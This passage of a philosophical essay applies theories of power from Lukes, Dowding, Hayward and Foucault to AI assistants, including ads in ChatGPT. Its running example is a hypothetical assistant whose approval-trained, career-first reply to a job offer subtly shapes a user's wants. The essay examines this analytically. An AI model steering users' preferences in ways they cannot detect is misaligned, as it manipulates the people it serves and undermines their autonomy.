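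In an interview with Boag in *New Philosopher* magazine, Dowding gave the example of British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2% of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, but Conservative and Labour governments both often did what the farmers wanted. Farming was strategically important, so the government's interests coincided with theirs. On this view, a maker would be lucky if career-first replies brought users back more often and nobody there had tried to achieve that.

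Lukes and Haglund object that systematic luck explains nothing. If outcomes keep matching a group's interests, something must be causing the match, and past decisions that could have gone differently are usually part of the cause. They point out that the Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that capitalists' advantages are partly a political choice. They cite investors whose decisions put strangers out of work as an example of power without intention. Inaction can also count as power, provided the agent could feasibly have acted and can be held responsible for not acting.

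Dowding told Boag that luck, in this sense, does not mean chance, and agreed that privilege reproduces itself. But when people act to keep an advantage, the remedy is different from when a process preserves it without anyone being aware of it. Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, also distinguishes morally between those who dominate knowingly and those who do so without realising it. Lukes and Dowding still disagreed in 2021, when Lukes wrote that where people seem to accept their own domination, Dowding appeals to luck, while he himself thinks it is likely to be power.

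"Luck" is a misleading word for the maker's position. If a company trains its assistant on users' approval, and users approve of replies that excite them about a new job, training favours such replies because people at the company chose approval as the measure. By Dowding's own test, the lucky, unlike the powerful, cannot respond when someone challenges their interests. A maker can respond by strengthening or removing the skew towards such replies. Dowding also lists information and a reputation for expertise among the resources that give people power, and makers have plenty of information and a growing reputation for expertise.

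Dowding is right about blame, however. A maker that has never checked for the skew is in a different moral position from one that measured it, saw that it was profitable and left it in place. Lukes would say that both have power, if the first could have found out about the skew, but anyone who accuses a maker has to say which kind it is.

Clarissa Hayward, another political scientist, thinks Lukes's view is too narrow. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue between the two (Hayward and Lukes 2012), she returns to his example of city housing. She argues that tying power to responsible agents leaves out serious and unequal constraints that people created and could often change, but that no identifiable agent controls. In *On Power and Responsibility*, Hayward argues that even if nobody is to blame for a relation of domination, the people whose actions helped produce it must try to understand and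 change it.

Lukes requires an identifiable agent, which makes housing a hard case for him because no landlord or lender can fix the market alone. An assistant's default is a much easier case because one company can change it in the next round of training. His requirement therefore causes less trouble here than in many of the cases it was meant for. Hayward's approach would be needed if the skew came from human writing in general and appeared in every company's assistant. One company could then correct its own assistant, but its users would still find the same skew in other assistants and in most of what they read.

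### Other extensions of Lukes to AI

Liu (2018), in *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three levels of AI power and maps them roughly onto Lukes's account. At the first level, AI displaces everyday decisions people used to make. The second concerns the direction in which societies develop, with effects on rights and values, and the third involves threats to humanity's existence. The mapping does not explain much, because these levels rank what is at stake while Lukes's dimensions distinguish how power works. Liu also argues that AI tends to make people feel inferior and to erode their means of checking power. This point is more useful for understanding assistants, because a user who assumes that the assistant knows better has less reason to wonder what it left out.

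In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) propose a fourth face of power, after the three that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes described. This "pre-emptive power" works by forecasting what is likely to happen and acting on the forecast before anyone makes a visible decision. For example, a hospital's predictive model may mark some patients as high-risk before a clinician has considered them. Tumin and Edelmann locate this power in whole systems of data, models, human routines and rules.

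The speed and the forecasting are new, but it is less clear that the kind of power is new. Putting some patients at the top of a queue sets an agenda, and Lukes's third dimension already included influence that comes before any conflict. An assistant might predict a user's restlessness and mention jobs elsewhere before the user has thought of moving. It would affect the user's wants earlier than the assistant in the original example, but through the kind of influence Lukes described in 1974. Tumin and Edelmann present their work as a discussion paper, and it has no detailed case that the fourth face of power explains and the three older faces don't.

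Their questions about accountability are more valuable than the new label. They ask who framed the objectives a system optimises, who chose the data, who set the thresholds for intervening, and who remains accountable when something goes wrong. For the career-first reply, the answer to each question is people at the maker, even though none of them chose the skew.

Bahrami (2025) coins the word "AIgemony" for a form of hegemony that AI makes possible. Hegemony is the dominance of a set of ideas that people come to take for granted. Bahrami denies that AI is an agent but says it has an "agential quality", due partly to how people use it and partly to the relative autonomy of its algorithms. This is a compromise between Lukes and Lazar, but it doesn't settle whom to hold responsible. Bahrami also argues that such dominance is unstable and does not automatically benefit a ruling elite. That seems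 right for learned skews, some of which probably benefit nobody.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising could give the maker the motive missing so far from the job example. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that ads would come to the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT, and listed five principles. The central one is that ads do not influence answers, and OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also promised to label ads, to keep conversations private from advertisers and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

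OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads, so somebody researching recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. At the end of August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its annualised advertising revenue was $1 billion. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system uses a custom language model to interpret what users intend over several turns of conversation and to run the ad auctions.

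Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) that Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put ads in AI products. But OpenAI has been unusually open about what it is selling. It tells prospective advertisers in its August statement, under the heading "Where decisions take shape", that people come to ChatGPT when they are planning a renovation, choosing software or looking for a job.

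A labelled ad below the answer is ordinary persuasion, and users can discount it. The conflict of interest concerns the answer itself. Schneier and Sanders ask whether an assistant recommends an airline because it suits the traveller or because the AI company gets paid for each mention. OpenAI says it does not do this. However, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether somebody has adjusted the answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning.

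Revenue could affect answers even if no advertiser did. A conversation about salaries, flats and removal vans offers many more places for an ad than one about the partner's feelings, and OpenAI's rules would allow no ads if the conversation turned to the user's mental health. If a maker compared new versions of its model partly by the revenue they brought in, it would tend to keep the ones that dwell on the move, even if nobody instructed the assistant to do so. There is no evidence that OpenAI selects models this way, and it says it puts users' trust and experience above revenue. But if the same model answered in both the free and paid versions, a user could not detect such selection by comparing them.

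OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is good news about the labelled ads, but it would not reveal a shift in the answers, because trust would also stay high if the answers had changed and nobody had noticed.

### The job offer, with a motive

In the case of the user with the job offer, the maker more plausibly holds power than the assistant does. The maker's staff chose what training would reward, and they could find the skew and correct it. On Lazar's view, that would give the maker a little power over this user and a great deal over its users as a whole. It would have to justify that power even if most of the users who moved were glad they did. On Lukes's account, the case for domination is incomplete as long as the maker has no stake in where the user lives.

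The case would be much stronger if the maker earned more when users moved and knowingly kept a framing that encouraged them to move. The user would then be serving the maker's interests because of a desire the maker had helped to produce, and would probably thank the assistant for its advice. Lukes would still need good reason to think that the user would have stayed without the assistant's influence before he could call this domination.

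## Foucault's position: governing people through their own choices

To settle the job offer case, Lukes needs to know what the user would have wanted without the assistant's influence. Michel Foucault distrusted questions of that kind. He thought the practices people share with others shape who they are and what they want, so there may be no purer set of wants to compare with their present one. He studied how people direct one another's behaviour and learn to direct their own, and in 1978 he began to call this governmentality.

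Foucault developed the idea in lectures at the Collège de France in early 1978, in the 1982 essay "The Subject and Power", and in a January 1984 interview that appears in *Ethics*, a collection of his later work. His vocabulary shifts between these texts. In the interview, he admitted that he was not sure he had used the right words when he first became interested in power.

### Saying yes to what people want

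In the 25 January lecture of *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault (1978) contrasted two ideas of what a ruler does. For medieval jurists, and later for Hobbes and Rousseau, the sovereign is the person who can say no to anyone's desire, and the difficulty is to explain what makes that refusal legitimate. The physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists, started from people's desires. One of them, François Quesnay, held that nobody can stop people from living where they think they will profit most.

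A government that accepts this and wants a larger population has to work on things that seem remote from family life, such as whether money reaches every region, whether exports create work, and whether imported food is worth the jobs lost to it, because ordering people to have children will achieve little. People then do as they like, and the population grows. Foucault said the ruler's problem is now "how to say yes to this desire".

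Quesnay's remark applies well to the user with a job offer in another city, because the user already wants the job to some degree and the reply builds on that desire.

In the lecture published as *Governmentality* (1978), Foucault pointed out that sixteenth-century writers used "government" for much more than the state. They asked how to govern oneself, how to govern others, whom to accept as a governor and, perhaps last, how a prince should govern the state. At first Foucault used "governmentality" mainly for the institutions and calculations by which modern states manage populations. By 1984 he used it for every practice through which free individuals try to steer one another, and for a person's relationship to themselves, and only this wider sense fits an AI assistant easily.

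### Power as action on other people's actions

"The Subject and Power" defines power as a way of acting on what other people do. The French verb *conduire* means to lead, and its reflexive form means to behave, so Foucault could describe power as conducting people's conduct. To govern in this sense is to shape which actions are open to other people, who still choose among them. Holding someone down is force rather than power, because it acts on their body and leaves them nothing to choose.

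It follows that people can exercise power only over someone who is free, meaning someone with several ways of acting or responding. In the 1984 interview, Foucault said that even where one side seems to have total power, the relation lasts only as long as the other person could still kill themselves, jump out of the window or kill their master. He rejected the complaint that if power is everywhere there can be no freedom, because on his definition power relations require freedom on both sides.

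The assistant's maker could defend it by pointing out that the user was free to ask about the partner at any time. For Dahl, that would almost clear the assistant, but for Foucault it only establishes that the exchange was the kind that can involve power.

The definition is broad enough to cover lovers, teachers and, Foucault said, the interview he was giving. Saying that an assistant's framing involves power in this sense is therefore not much of an accusation, and Foucault needed a way to identify the cases that should worry people.

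### Strategic games, technologies of government and states of domination

In 1984 Foucault distinguished three levels of power. One is strategic games, in which people ordinarily try to steer each other, and those being steered dodge or steer back. These relations can reverse. Foucault suggested that a young interviewer may be intimidated by an older philosopher at first, but the philosopher may be the nervous one by the end of the conversation.

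In a state of domination, the power relation has become fixed. Foucault gave what he called a very simplified example, conventional marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife had some power, since she could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but none of these tactics ever reversed her position.

Technologies of government lie between the two. They are the established methods people use to run an institution or, in Foucault's example, a household. He thought they deserved close study because states of domination are very often set up and maintained through them.

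In *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) notes that Foucault wavers between treating the scheme as a continuum, with games at one end and domination at the other, and treating it as a division into separate kinds. Freyenhagen also finds in Foucault's work the idea of "effects of domination", which arise when people accept a power relation as though it were inevitable and fixed.

A user can object to an assistant's reply and get a different one, so a single conversation looks like a strategic game. But the objection doesn't change the default for the next person who asks, so the default is better described as a technology of government. The user's situation is far from a state of domination, because they can close the app and call a friend. An effect of domination is easier to imagine, since someone who has taken every large decision to an assistant for years might come to think that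 making a decision consists of working through its usual headings.

### How people become subjects

"The Subject and Power" distinguishes two meanings of the word "subject". A person can be subject to someone else's control, or tied to an identity by what they believe about themselves. Foucault thought that tying people to an identity is often a way of controlling them. Someone who has learned to see themselves as an underachiever, or as a good mother, will correct their own behaviour to fit the norms that go with that description, without being ordered to.

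Foucault said in the interview that the subject is a form, "not a substance", and that the form varies. People relate to themselves in one way when they vote or speak at a meeting and in another when they pursue a sexual relationship. They take an active part in forming themselves, but they do not invent the methods, which their culture proposes, suggests or imposes.

One of Foucault's examples was hysteria. Doctors in nineteenth-century asylums observed its great outbreaks exactly where people were under the most pressure to see themselves as mad. Foucault meant that patients actively took on the role of mad person in relation to the doctor who declared them mad. He did not conclude that madness was unreal or psychiatry false, and he complained that people kept attributing that view to him.

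### Where this departs from Lukes

Foucault was suspicious of the idea behind questions like Lukes's, that repression hides a human nature which returns once the repression is removed. He accepted that a colonized people that throws off its colonizers is liberated in the strict sense. But its members must still work out how to live, and they cannot settle that by looking to what they wanted before colonization.

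Lukes and Foucault disagree less than it first appears. A person can have relative autonomy, in Lukes's sense, without having a true self. But the phrase Lukes borrowed from Spinoza, about people's own nature, relies on the idea of a true self, which Foucault questioned. Lukes has complained that Foucault's late work merely restates what everybody knows about socialization.

The two also differ over who holds power. Lukes wants an agent to hold responsible, while Foucault treated power as a relation and could describe how a practice steers people without first finding a person or company behind it. For example, the idea that good advice is specific and actionable is common to careers offices, self-help books, the raters who compare an assistant's replies and the users who like such replies. But Foucault also recognized that some people try to control others, and he described them as free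 individuals with certain instruments at their disposal, which fits an assistant's maker well.

It is less clear whether the assistant itself could be a party to the relation. Foucault confined power to relations between people and used "capacity" for what people can do to things. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* objects that excluding machines is itself a move in a power strategy, and argues that generative AI resists its users when it produces more than they asked for. That argument concerns people's power over machines, but the user with the job offer is the one subject to power.

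Finally, Foucault insisted that power produces abilities. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that the same drills made soldiers both more capable and more obedient. In the interview, he said he saw nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than the pupils, tells them what to do and passes on skills, but that the arbitrary use of that authority must be prevented. By 2005 Lukes agreed that power can benefit people, but he weighed the benefit and the harm separately, whereas in Foucault's cases both tend to come from the same training.

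If people have no true interests for power to violate, it is unclear what a critic could object to. Nancy Fraser, Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor all pressed Foucault on this in the 1980s. Freyenhagen replies that Foucault had a clear standard, which was that people should play their games of power with as little domination as possible. This gives critics a basis for objecting to domination, but it doesn't help them judge an influence that is strong and one-sided yet easy to leave.

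### Confiding, taking advice and learning to ask

Foucault's approach directs attention away from the moment of decision and towards habits. Three of them matter for people who use assistants.

Users confide in AI assistants, and Foucault treated confession as a technique of power. On 8 February 1978 he described a form of power modelled on the shepherd, who watches over the whole flock and each sheep, and uses his power for their good. The Christian Church built institutions on this model, and confession became one of their main techniques. Believers had to examine their consciences and hide nothing from the person who directed them.

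Dolezal (2023), in *Sustaining Significance of Confessional Form*, traces the confessional technique from the Church, through courts and clinics, to the modern opinion survey. The case study is a Czech household panel that ran from 2015 to 2018. Interviewers asked people in person, using closed questions, whether they were politically left or right. Researchers then used recordings to find and repair faulty answers. Dolezal argues that respondents learn from this procedure to have an attitude of the required form, so the survey does more than collect attitudes they already had.

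Something similar could happen with the job offer. To get useful advice, the user has to say what they hope for and fear, perhaps including things they have not told their partner. Suppose the assistant then asks whether growth, security or the relationship matters most. The user picks growth, partly because a question with three options seems to call for one answer. From then on, the assistant treats this answer as a fact about the user, and the user may come to believe it too.

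Assistants also give advice in particular vocabularies. An assistant using the language of productivity talks about the user's goals, trade-offs and career trajectory, and treats the partner's wish to stay as a constraint. In the language of wellbeing, the user has needs and boundaries, and the partner's wish becomes a reason to communicate better. Both vocabularies imply norms about how a sensible adult behaves, such as that one should keep growing and not let resentment build up. Neither rules out staying, but loyalty, or what one owes to a place, is hard to express in either, and a user who is offered only these terms may not notice that others exist.

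The third habit develops over months. Users find that a vague worry gets a vague reply, while a list of criteria gets a neat comparison, so they start to arrive with criteria. This skill helps many people make better decisions, but it also favours aims that are easy to state and compare. A salary fits in a table as a number, while the partner's attachment to the city becomes "partner prefers current location", which leaves out much of what that attachment involves.

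In *Digital Governmentality*, Lagdameo (2025) treats ChatGPT and similar systems as technologies of power that structure how users behave, organize what they can do and determine what counts as true or relevant "under the guise of neutrality and efficiency". In this account, they discipline individuals and regulate populations at once, much as the institutions Foucault studied did. This description fits assistants because they reply to each user personally while applying a default to everyone.

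But "determine" is too strong, even by Foucault's standards. A user who can contradict the assistant and look elsewhere still has several ways to respond, and the assistant can at most make some of them more likely. Lagdameo's point about neutrality is more persuasive. A reply that covers both sides under clear headings looks as though it reflects nobody's view of life, so users have little reason to ask where the headings came from.

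### From profiles and rankings to conversation

Scholars were applying Foucault to computer systems well before ChatGPT. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, writing with Thomas Berns in 2013, described an "algorithmic governmentality" in which organizations gather traces of what people do, search them for correlations, and use the resulting profiles to anticipate behaviour and adjust people's surroundings in advance. Rouvroy and Berns were struck that organizations could do this by linking scraps of data to statistical patterns, without addressing people or asking them to explain themselves.

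The legal scholar Karen Yeung started from the nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) observes that a search engine may rank hundreds of thousands of pages, while most people visit only those on the first page or two. A hypernudge is a nudge that a system keeps updating for each individual. A speed hump is the same for every driver, including ambulance drivers, whereas Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic and works out another route if the driver ignores a suggested turn.

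Yeung contrasts the hypernudge with the discipline that Foucault associated with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. The Panopticon relied on the discomfort of possibly being seen, whereas people find a hypernudge convenient and welcome it.

Both accounts need adjusting for an assistant that works through conversation. Rouvroy's systems can do without the person's own story, but an assistant can hardly begin without it, so it is closer to confession than to profiling. A search engine ranks other people's pages, while an assistant composes the reasons itself, in words the user may repeat to their partner that evening. Yeung assumes a designer who prefers some outcome and builds the system to bring it about, but an assistant may put careers first even though nobody who made it prefers that.

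The comparison with Google Maps still partly holds. If the user says that the partner doesn't want to move, the assistant might suggest good ways to raise the subject, which is a new route to the same destination. But the user can also object that this wasn't the question, ask why the partner came last, and have the whole answer reorganized, which nobody could do with a page of search results. Conversation thus gives users more room to resist than ranking did, but it also gives the system more intimate information to use.

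### Designs are not effects

The main criticism of all this work is that it describes how systems are designed and assumes that the designs work. A system may encourage people to see themselves as managers of their own careers, but they may ignore it. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful but does not measure how much any of them influenced people. In one of Yeung's examples, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions would affect what they posted. The experiment caused an outcry, but Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that the share of positive or negative words in people's posts changed by about a tenth of a percentage point at most.

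The objection applies equally to the three habits described above. People who confide in an assistant could plausibly come to describe themselves in its terms, but that doesn't show that they do. Users might adopt the language of trade-offs while they type and drop it as soon as they talk to their partner.

In a discussion published in 1980, a group of historians objected to Foucault that real prisons were nothing like Bentham's plan. He agreed, and said that the prisoners had stubbornly resisted what the planners intended. But he denied that this made the plans only dreams. Even failed plans, he argued, shaped institutions and how people perceived and judged what went on inside them.

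This reply succeeds for part of the claim. If raters, engineers and users all come to think that a good answer about a job offer has headings, criteria and next steps, then a shared standard has changed, whatever any single user goes on to want. But the reply does not show that users' wants have changed. That would require studying users, for instance by comparing how new and long-standing users describe a decision in their first message, and checking whether the long-standing users describe it to friends in the same way.

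### The person the reply addresses

For Foucault, the job offer case depends on what kind of person the exchange encourages the user to be, not on whether the user would otherwise have stayed. In the career-first reply, the assistant treats the user as someone with prospects to develop who also has a partner to consider. If it had first asked what the user and their partner had said to each other so far, it would have been treating the user as part of a couple making a joint decision.

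Each reply makes some next steps feel natural. After the career-first reply, asking about negotiating the salary is easy, and after the other, putting the phone down and going into the next room is easy. Neither reply is neutral or closer to the user's real self, and the user can also refuse the role that either one offers. Foucault called such refusal "counter-conduct", and his examples included medieval mystics who claimed to reach God without a priest's guidance.

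A reader can see much of this in the transcript without knowing what the user wanted beforehand, but cannot tell from it whether the user accepted the invitation.

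## The objection that this is ordinary socialization

Suppose the user took on the role that the career-first reply offered and now wants the job more than before. A sceptic can accept this and still ask what is unusual about it. People ordinarily acquire wants, values and roles from family, school, friends, media and culture, a process called socialization. The user's parents praised good marks, their school held careers days, and their colleagues talk about promotions at lunch. If none of these people held hidden power over the user, it seems odd that a company could gain it in ten minutes.

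Lukes raises this objection himself. On page 144 he writes that much of what people take to be true, right and good comes from enculturation, and that even their considered beliefs rest on countless others they take for granted. He then asks what could make the shaping of beliefs and preferences count as domination. A post on Social Theory Applied suggests that connecting socialization with power was probably Lukes's main achievement in defining social power, so the objection concerns the most original part of his theory.

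The argument runs as follows.

1. Everyone gets their wants largely from other people.
2. Anyone who shapes another person's wants exercises third-dimensional power over that person.
3. Parents, teachers and friends shape people's wants, usually far more than an assistant does.
4. So either parents, teachers and friends exercise the same power as the assistant's maker, or shaping wants is not enough for power and some further criterion separates the maker from them.
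5. If they all exercise it, calling the maker powerful is no particular complaint about the maker.
6. If there is a further criterion, then it is that criterion, and not the shaping of wants, that makes the maker powerful.

Lukes accepted the second step only with a condition. In 1974 he counted shaping a person's wants as power only when it worked against that person's interests. Lazar comes closer to accepting the step as it stands. He counts even honest evidence as power when it changes someone's mind, and then asks whether the power is justified. The argument doesn't refute either of them, but it means that Lukes has to defend his condition about interests and Lazar his test of justification.

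### Everyone influences everyone

Lukes writes on page 30, "Clearly, we all affect each other in countless ways all the time." In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, he says that power in its thinnest sense is the capacity of some source to produce effects, as in "horsepower." Nobody objects to an assistant just for having effects.

Schools have a very large effect on what people want. Dahl wrote in *Who Governs?* that almost all American adults had undergone "some degree of indoctrination through the schools". Lukes quotes the line on page 27 to show that the pluralists knew about thought control but didn't use that knowledge. A sceptic can use the same line to argue that if nearly everybody has had the same schooling, including the people on both sides of most disputes, the fact that school shaped somebody's wants does little to show who has power over whom.

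The user's ambition also existed before they opened the app. Parents and teachers spent years producing it, and the assistant's reply may only have made it more prominent in the user's mind for an evening. A defender of the power claim might answer that one company reaches hundreds of millions of people, but a national curriculum reaches millions too, and pupils, unlike ChatGPT's users, have no choice. Reach may make an influence more important, but it cannot be the only difference between an AI company and an education ministry.

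By 2005 Lukes counted parents and teachers among the powerful. He cites the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who describes parenting, apprenticeship and therapy as uses of power that make the other person more capable. One of his examples is Plato's Socrates, who bullied young men in argument until they were confused, so that they might come to know and govern themselves. If such cases count as power, it is no longer awkward to call a mother powerful, but only because calling someone powerful no longer criticizes them.

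### No uninfluenced user to compare with

Anyone who attributes power to an assistant must make a claim about what the user would have wanted without it. Without the assistant, the user might type the question into a search engine, read two articles by recruitment firms, see an advertisement for a removal company and ring a friend. Each of these would also shape what the user wanted, as would its absence.

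Bradshaw, the first published critic of Lukes's book, raised this difficulty in 1976. Lukes had tied B's real interests to what B would choose independently of A's power. But when A withdraws, other people still influence B, and some of them may also be exercising power. An investigator who removes them one by one to find B's own preferences comes "ever closer to a ridiculously barren, asocial arena", a phrase of Bradshaw's that Lukes quotes. A person who grew up without any social influence would have no opinion about things like job offers.

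Ted Benton, who in 1981 raised the problem of a third party influencing B, also argued that if we have to imagine B after a completely different upbringing, it is hard to see why the person choosing would still be B. What the user would want without the parents and schools that taught them to value advancement is therefore poor evidence of what they really want.

Lukes only ever required B to be free of A's power, which partly answers the objection. His later view that real interests depend on what an investigator is trying to explain also helps, and he gives examples on page 148. An investigator who gives a materialist explanation of why workers settle for compromises under capitalism will take their real interests to be material. A rational choice theorist may instead mean what would be best for people if their situation did not restrict their options, and neither investigator has to imagine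 a person without a society.

Comparing people under different influences is enough to support the causal claim, even if no one is free of influence. Doctors who want to know whether a drug raises blood pressure compare people who take it with similar people who don't, even though salt and worry about money can affect blood pressure in both groups. Crenson's comparison of East Chicago and Gary worked in roughly the same way, since both towns were subject to many influences. But the towns differed in their party organizations as well as their employers, which makes it harder to attribute their different outcomes to US Steel alone. A researcher could likewise compare users who got a career-first reply with users who got a partner-first reply, or with users who only searched the web.

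Comparing what a user wants after talking to the assistant with what they would have wanted without it cannot show which want is the user's own. Suppose the user wants to go after an evening with the assistant, but would have wanted to stay after an evening of searching online and calling a friend. The assistant made a difference, but that does not mean the wish to stay was the real one, since it would have come from the search results and the friend.

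Lukes's best evidence, the change of mind in the women's groups of Andhra Pradesh, has this problem. He finds it compelling only if no "third source" was putting pressure on the members. But the groups were a new influence, and presumably an important one. Lukes must mean that talking things over with other women is different from being under pressure. That is plausible, but both are kinds of influence, and the idea of independence from A is not enough to tell them apart.

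### Whose values decide

If no comparison can identify what a person really wants, an observer has to decide. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) lists this reliance on an observer among the main criticisms of Lukes. Because he defines interests by hypothetical desires, the actual preferences of people subject to power do not represent their real interests.

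Marxism gave the observer a theory of what to look for. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács held that a class has a correct consciousness, which follows from its position in production and is neither the sum nor the average of what its members think. Workers who thought otherwise had false consciousness. Lukes rejects this as implausible because it treats people as merely bearers of social roles. Bradshaw accordingly accused Lukes of "employing a Marxian notion in a very non-Marxist way". Lukes had kept the idea of real interests but not the theory of history behind it, so he needed another basis for the idea.

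Lukes relied on B's own choice, but critics doubt that this keeps out the observer's judgment. *Power and formation* (1987), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, argues that Lukes slides into paternalism despite his libertarian intentions. Seeing people as deluded risks treating them as less than fully autonomous, and on Lukes's view the social critic still seems best placed to identify an oppressed group's interests. The political scientist Colin Hay criticized Lukes more harshly in 1997, writing that he relies on a "deeply condescending conception of the social subject as an ideological dupe", whom an enlightened academic looks down on from an ivory tower.

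Lukes replies on pages 149 and 150 that a critic can speak of false consciousness without claiming private access to the truth. He uses the term for the effect of a power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and presenting as natural arrangements that could be different. It is hard to deny that such power exists, but its effects are always partial. Lukes quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo, who denies that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery are "cultural dopes". Many of them know what leads to success in their culture, and their income may depend on it. Similarly, the user with the job offer may know that careers are not everything and still have rent to pay.

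This answers the charge of condescension well. Saying that a garage misled a driver about the brakes does not insult the driver, because it could happen to anyone. However, a second mechanic can inspect the brakes. In the career-first reply every statement is true, and no expert can establish how much a salary should count against a partner's attachment to a city. Lukes's defence therefore works best where there is a fact to be misled about. Many of the questions people bring to assistants are not about such a fact, and those are where the critic's own values can most influence the critic's judgement.

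In an encyclopedia article on power, Lukes (2012) asks how anyone could establish that people agree because somebody misled them, and observes that mainstream neoclassical economics avoids the question. Hay instead tried to redefine power so that a researcher could identify it without passing judgement on it. *Power and Contentment* (1998) argues that his definition fails to do this and that the radical conception can be made to work. Lukes would not want to separate identifying power from judging it, because he holds that to say something is in a person's interests is already to say that they have some claim to it (p. 37).

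If that is right, this kind of criticism always risks paternalism, and a better definition will not remove the risk. A critic who felt sure that the user really wanted to stay with their partner might persuade the assistant's maker to put the partner first in every reply. The critic's values would then have replaced the raters' preferences, and users still would not have chosen the framing.

### Lukes's own use of the objection

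Lukes used the socialization argument against Foucault's late idea that people form themselves through practices they find in their culture. On page 97 Lukes answers that this restates "some elementary sociological commonplaces", namely that people learn the roles their society offers, internalize them and may experience them as freely chosen. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim liked to say that freedom itself could be the fruit of regulation. Foucault added the idea that employers, doctors, teachers and social workers govern people when they pass on such roles. Lukes thinks anyone who says this needs criteria for when governing amounts to domination. He points out that Foucault eventually sought such criteria himself, when he distinguished states of domination from ordinary strategic games.

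Most of this criticism also applies to Lukes himself. In 1974 he listed "the processes of socialization" among the mundane forms of thought control (p. 27), which is the same commonplace in more alarming language. He also needed a criterion to stop every upbringing from counting as power. In his favour, he built one into his definition from the start, while Foucault wrote for years as though nobody could escape domination. But Foucault is in the better position on the point the sceptic presses hardest, because a critic can apply his eventual criterion, how fixed and one-sided a relation is, without knowing what the weaker party really wants.

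A familiar point may also be worth restating if people have stopped noticing it. Lukes concedes something like this when he says Foucault's exaggerations inspired much valuable research into how, and how far, institutions actually make people governable.

### Education and indoctrination

The best reply to the sceptic is that the same argument applies to schools, where it would erase the difference between education and indoctrination. Every school shapes what its pupils want. There are no uninfluenced children to compare them with, because children who stay at home learn from their parents and the television. And anyone who calls a school's teaching indoctrination relies on values of their own. If these points reduce an assistant's influence to mere socialization, they do the same to any school's. But hardly anyone, and probably not the sceptic, believes that a history teacher who gives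 the class two conflicting accounts of a war is doing the same thing as one who punishes pupils for doubting the official account.

An influence can be ordinary and still be harmful. In John Stuart Mill's account, Victorian wives had learned submission through "the whole force of education", which was a normal upbringing for a girl at the time. Lukes also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's case of an Indian woman who did heavy labour at a brick kiln. The kiln never promoted women or let them learn the skills open to men, and she regarded this as natural and normal. Nussbaum attributes such responses to "lifelong socialization and absence of information".

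The sociologist Barrington Moore made a related complaint in 1967 about people who speak of culture as if it passed from one generation to the next by inertia. He argued that preserving a value system takes work, and that people have done it by jailing others, bribing them, making heroes of them and teaching them. Moore thought that talk of inertia hides the interests and privileges this work serves. The word "socialization" can also hide them.

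Clarissa Hayward's study of two schools in Connecticut, which Lukes discusses on pages 103 to 106, shows what a theorist loses by giving up the distinction. North End Community School served a fairly poor, largely black city neighbourhood. Its teachers insisted on obedience and punished even trivial offences, partly to protect the children from the dangers of the street. At Fair View, which served the children of white suburban managers and professionals, pupils helped to make the rules and sometimes argued with authority almost to the point of confrontation. Hayward nevertheless concluded that Fair View's norms limited people just as firmly, and that breaking them brought punishment at least as severe. In her view, other people's actions shape everyone's thinking and values, so no one can draw a line between free action and action that others have shaped.

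Lukes answers that norms can liberate as well as constrain, and that Fair View's norms encouraged pupils to criticize rules. He has the stronger argument, because a pupil who may argue with a rule has a freedom that a pupil punished for arguing lacks, even though adults taught both how to behave. But Hayward noticed that people at Fair View, for all their arguing, took the purposes of learning for granted. Likewise, an assistant will respond to any objection the user thinks of, but this does little to help with the ones they miss.

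A careful sceptic will reply that education and indoctrination both shape what pupils want, so the difference between them lies in things like honesty and tolerance of questions. This is correct, and it limits what the socialization argument can establish. An assistant's influence may resemble socialization and still be objectionable, because some socialization is objectionable. But showing that an assistant changed what a user wanted is not enough to show that anybody dominated the user.

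Critics can still use Lukes's concept to identify cases in which one party has shaped what another wants, so that the other's contentment is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. But they need a further test to decide which of these cases are domination.

The shaping of wants is still relevant even if a test is needed to separate this kind of power from ordinary socialization, though the last step of the sceptic's argument implies otherwise. Lack of consent separates theft from a sale, but there is no theft unless somebody takes something. Similarly, a critic might decide that the maker's concealed motive made a reply objectionable, but if the reply left the user's wants unchanged, the maker at most attempted this kind of power.

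### The same words from a friend

The user could instead describe the offer to a career-minded friend and ask what to consider. If the friend said exactly what the assistant wrote, with the career first and the partner last, and the user came to want the job more by the same amount, few people would say that the friend had exercised power. The sceptic will ask why the assistant's maker is any different when the words and the effect are identical.

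Lukes's condition about interests does not distinguish the friend from the maker. Suppose the user moves, regrets it, and would have stayed but for that evening. The friend then changed the user's course against the user's interests, just as the maker would have. By the 1974 definition the friend exercised power, at least if the friend could have foreseen the harm. This sounds odd when said of a well-meaning friend, but it is consistent. Lukes meant to distinguish harmful shaping from harmless shaping, whether a company or a friend does it.

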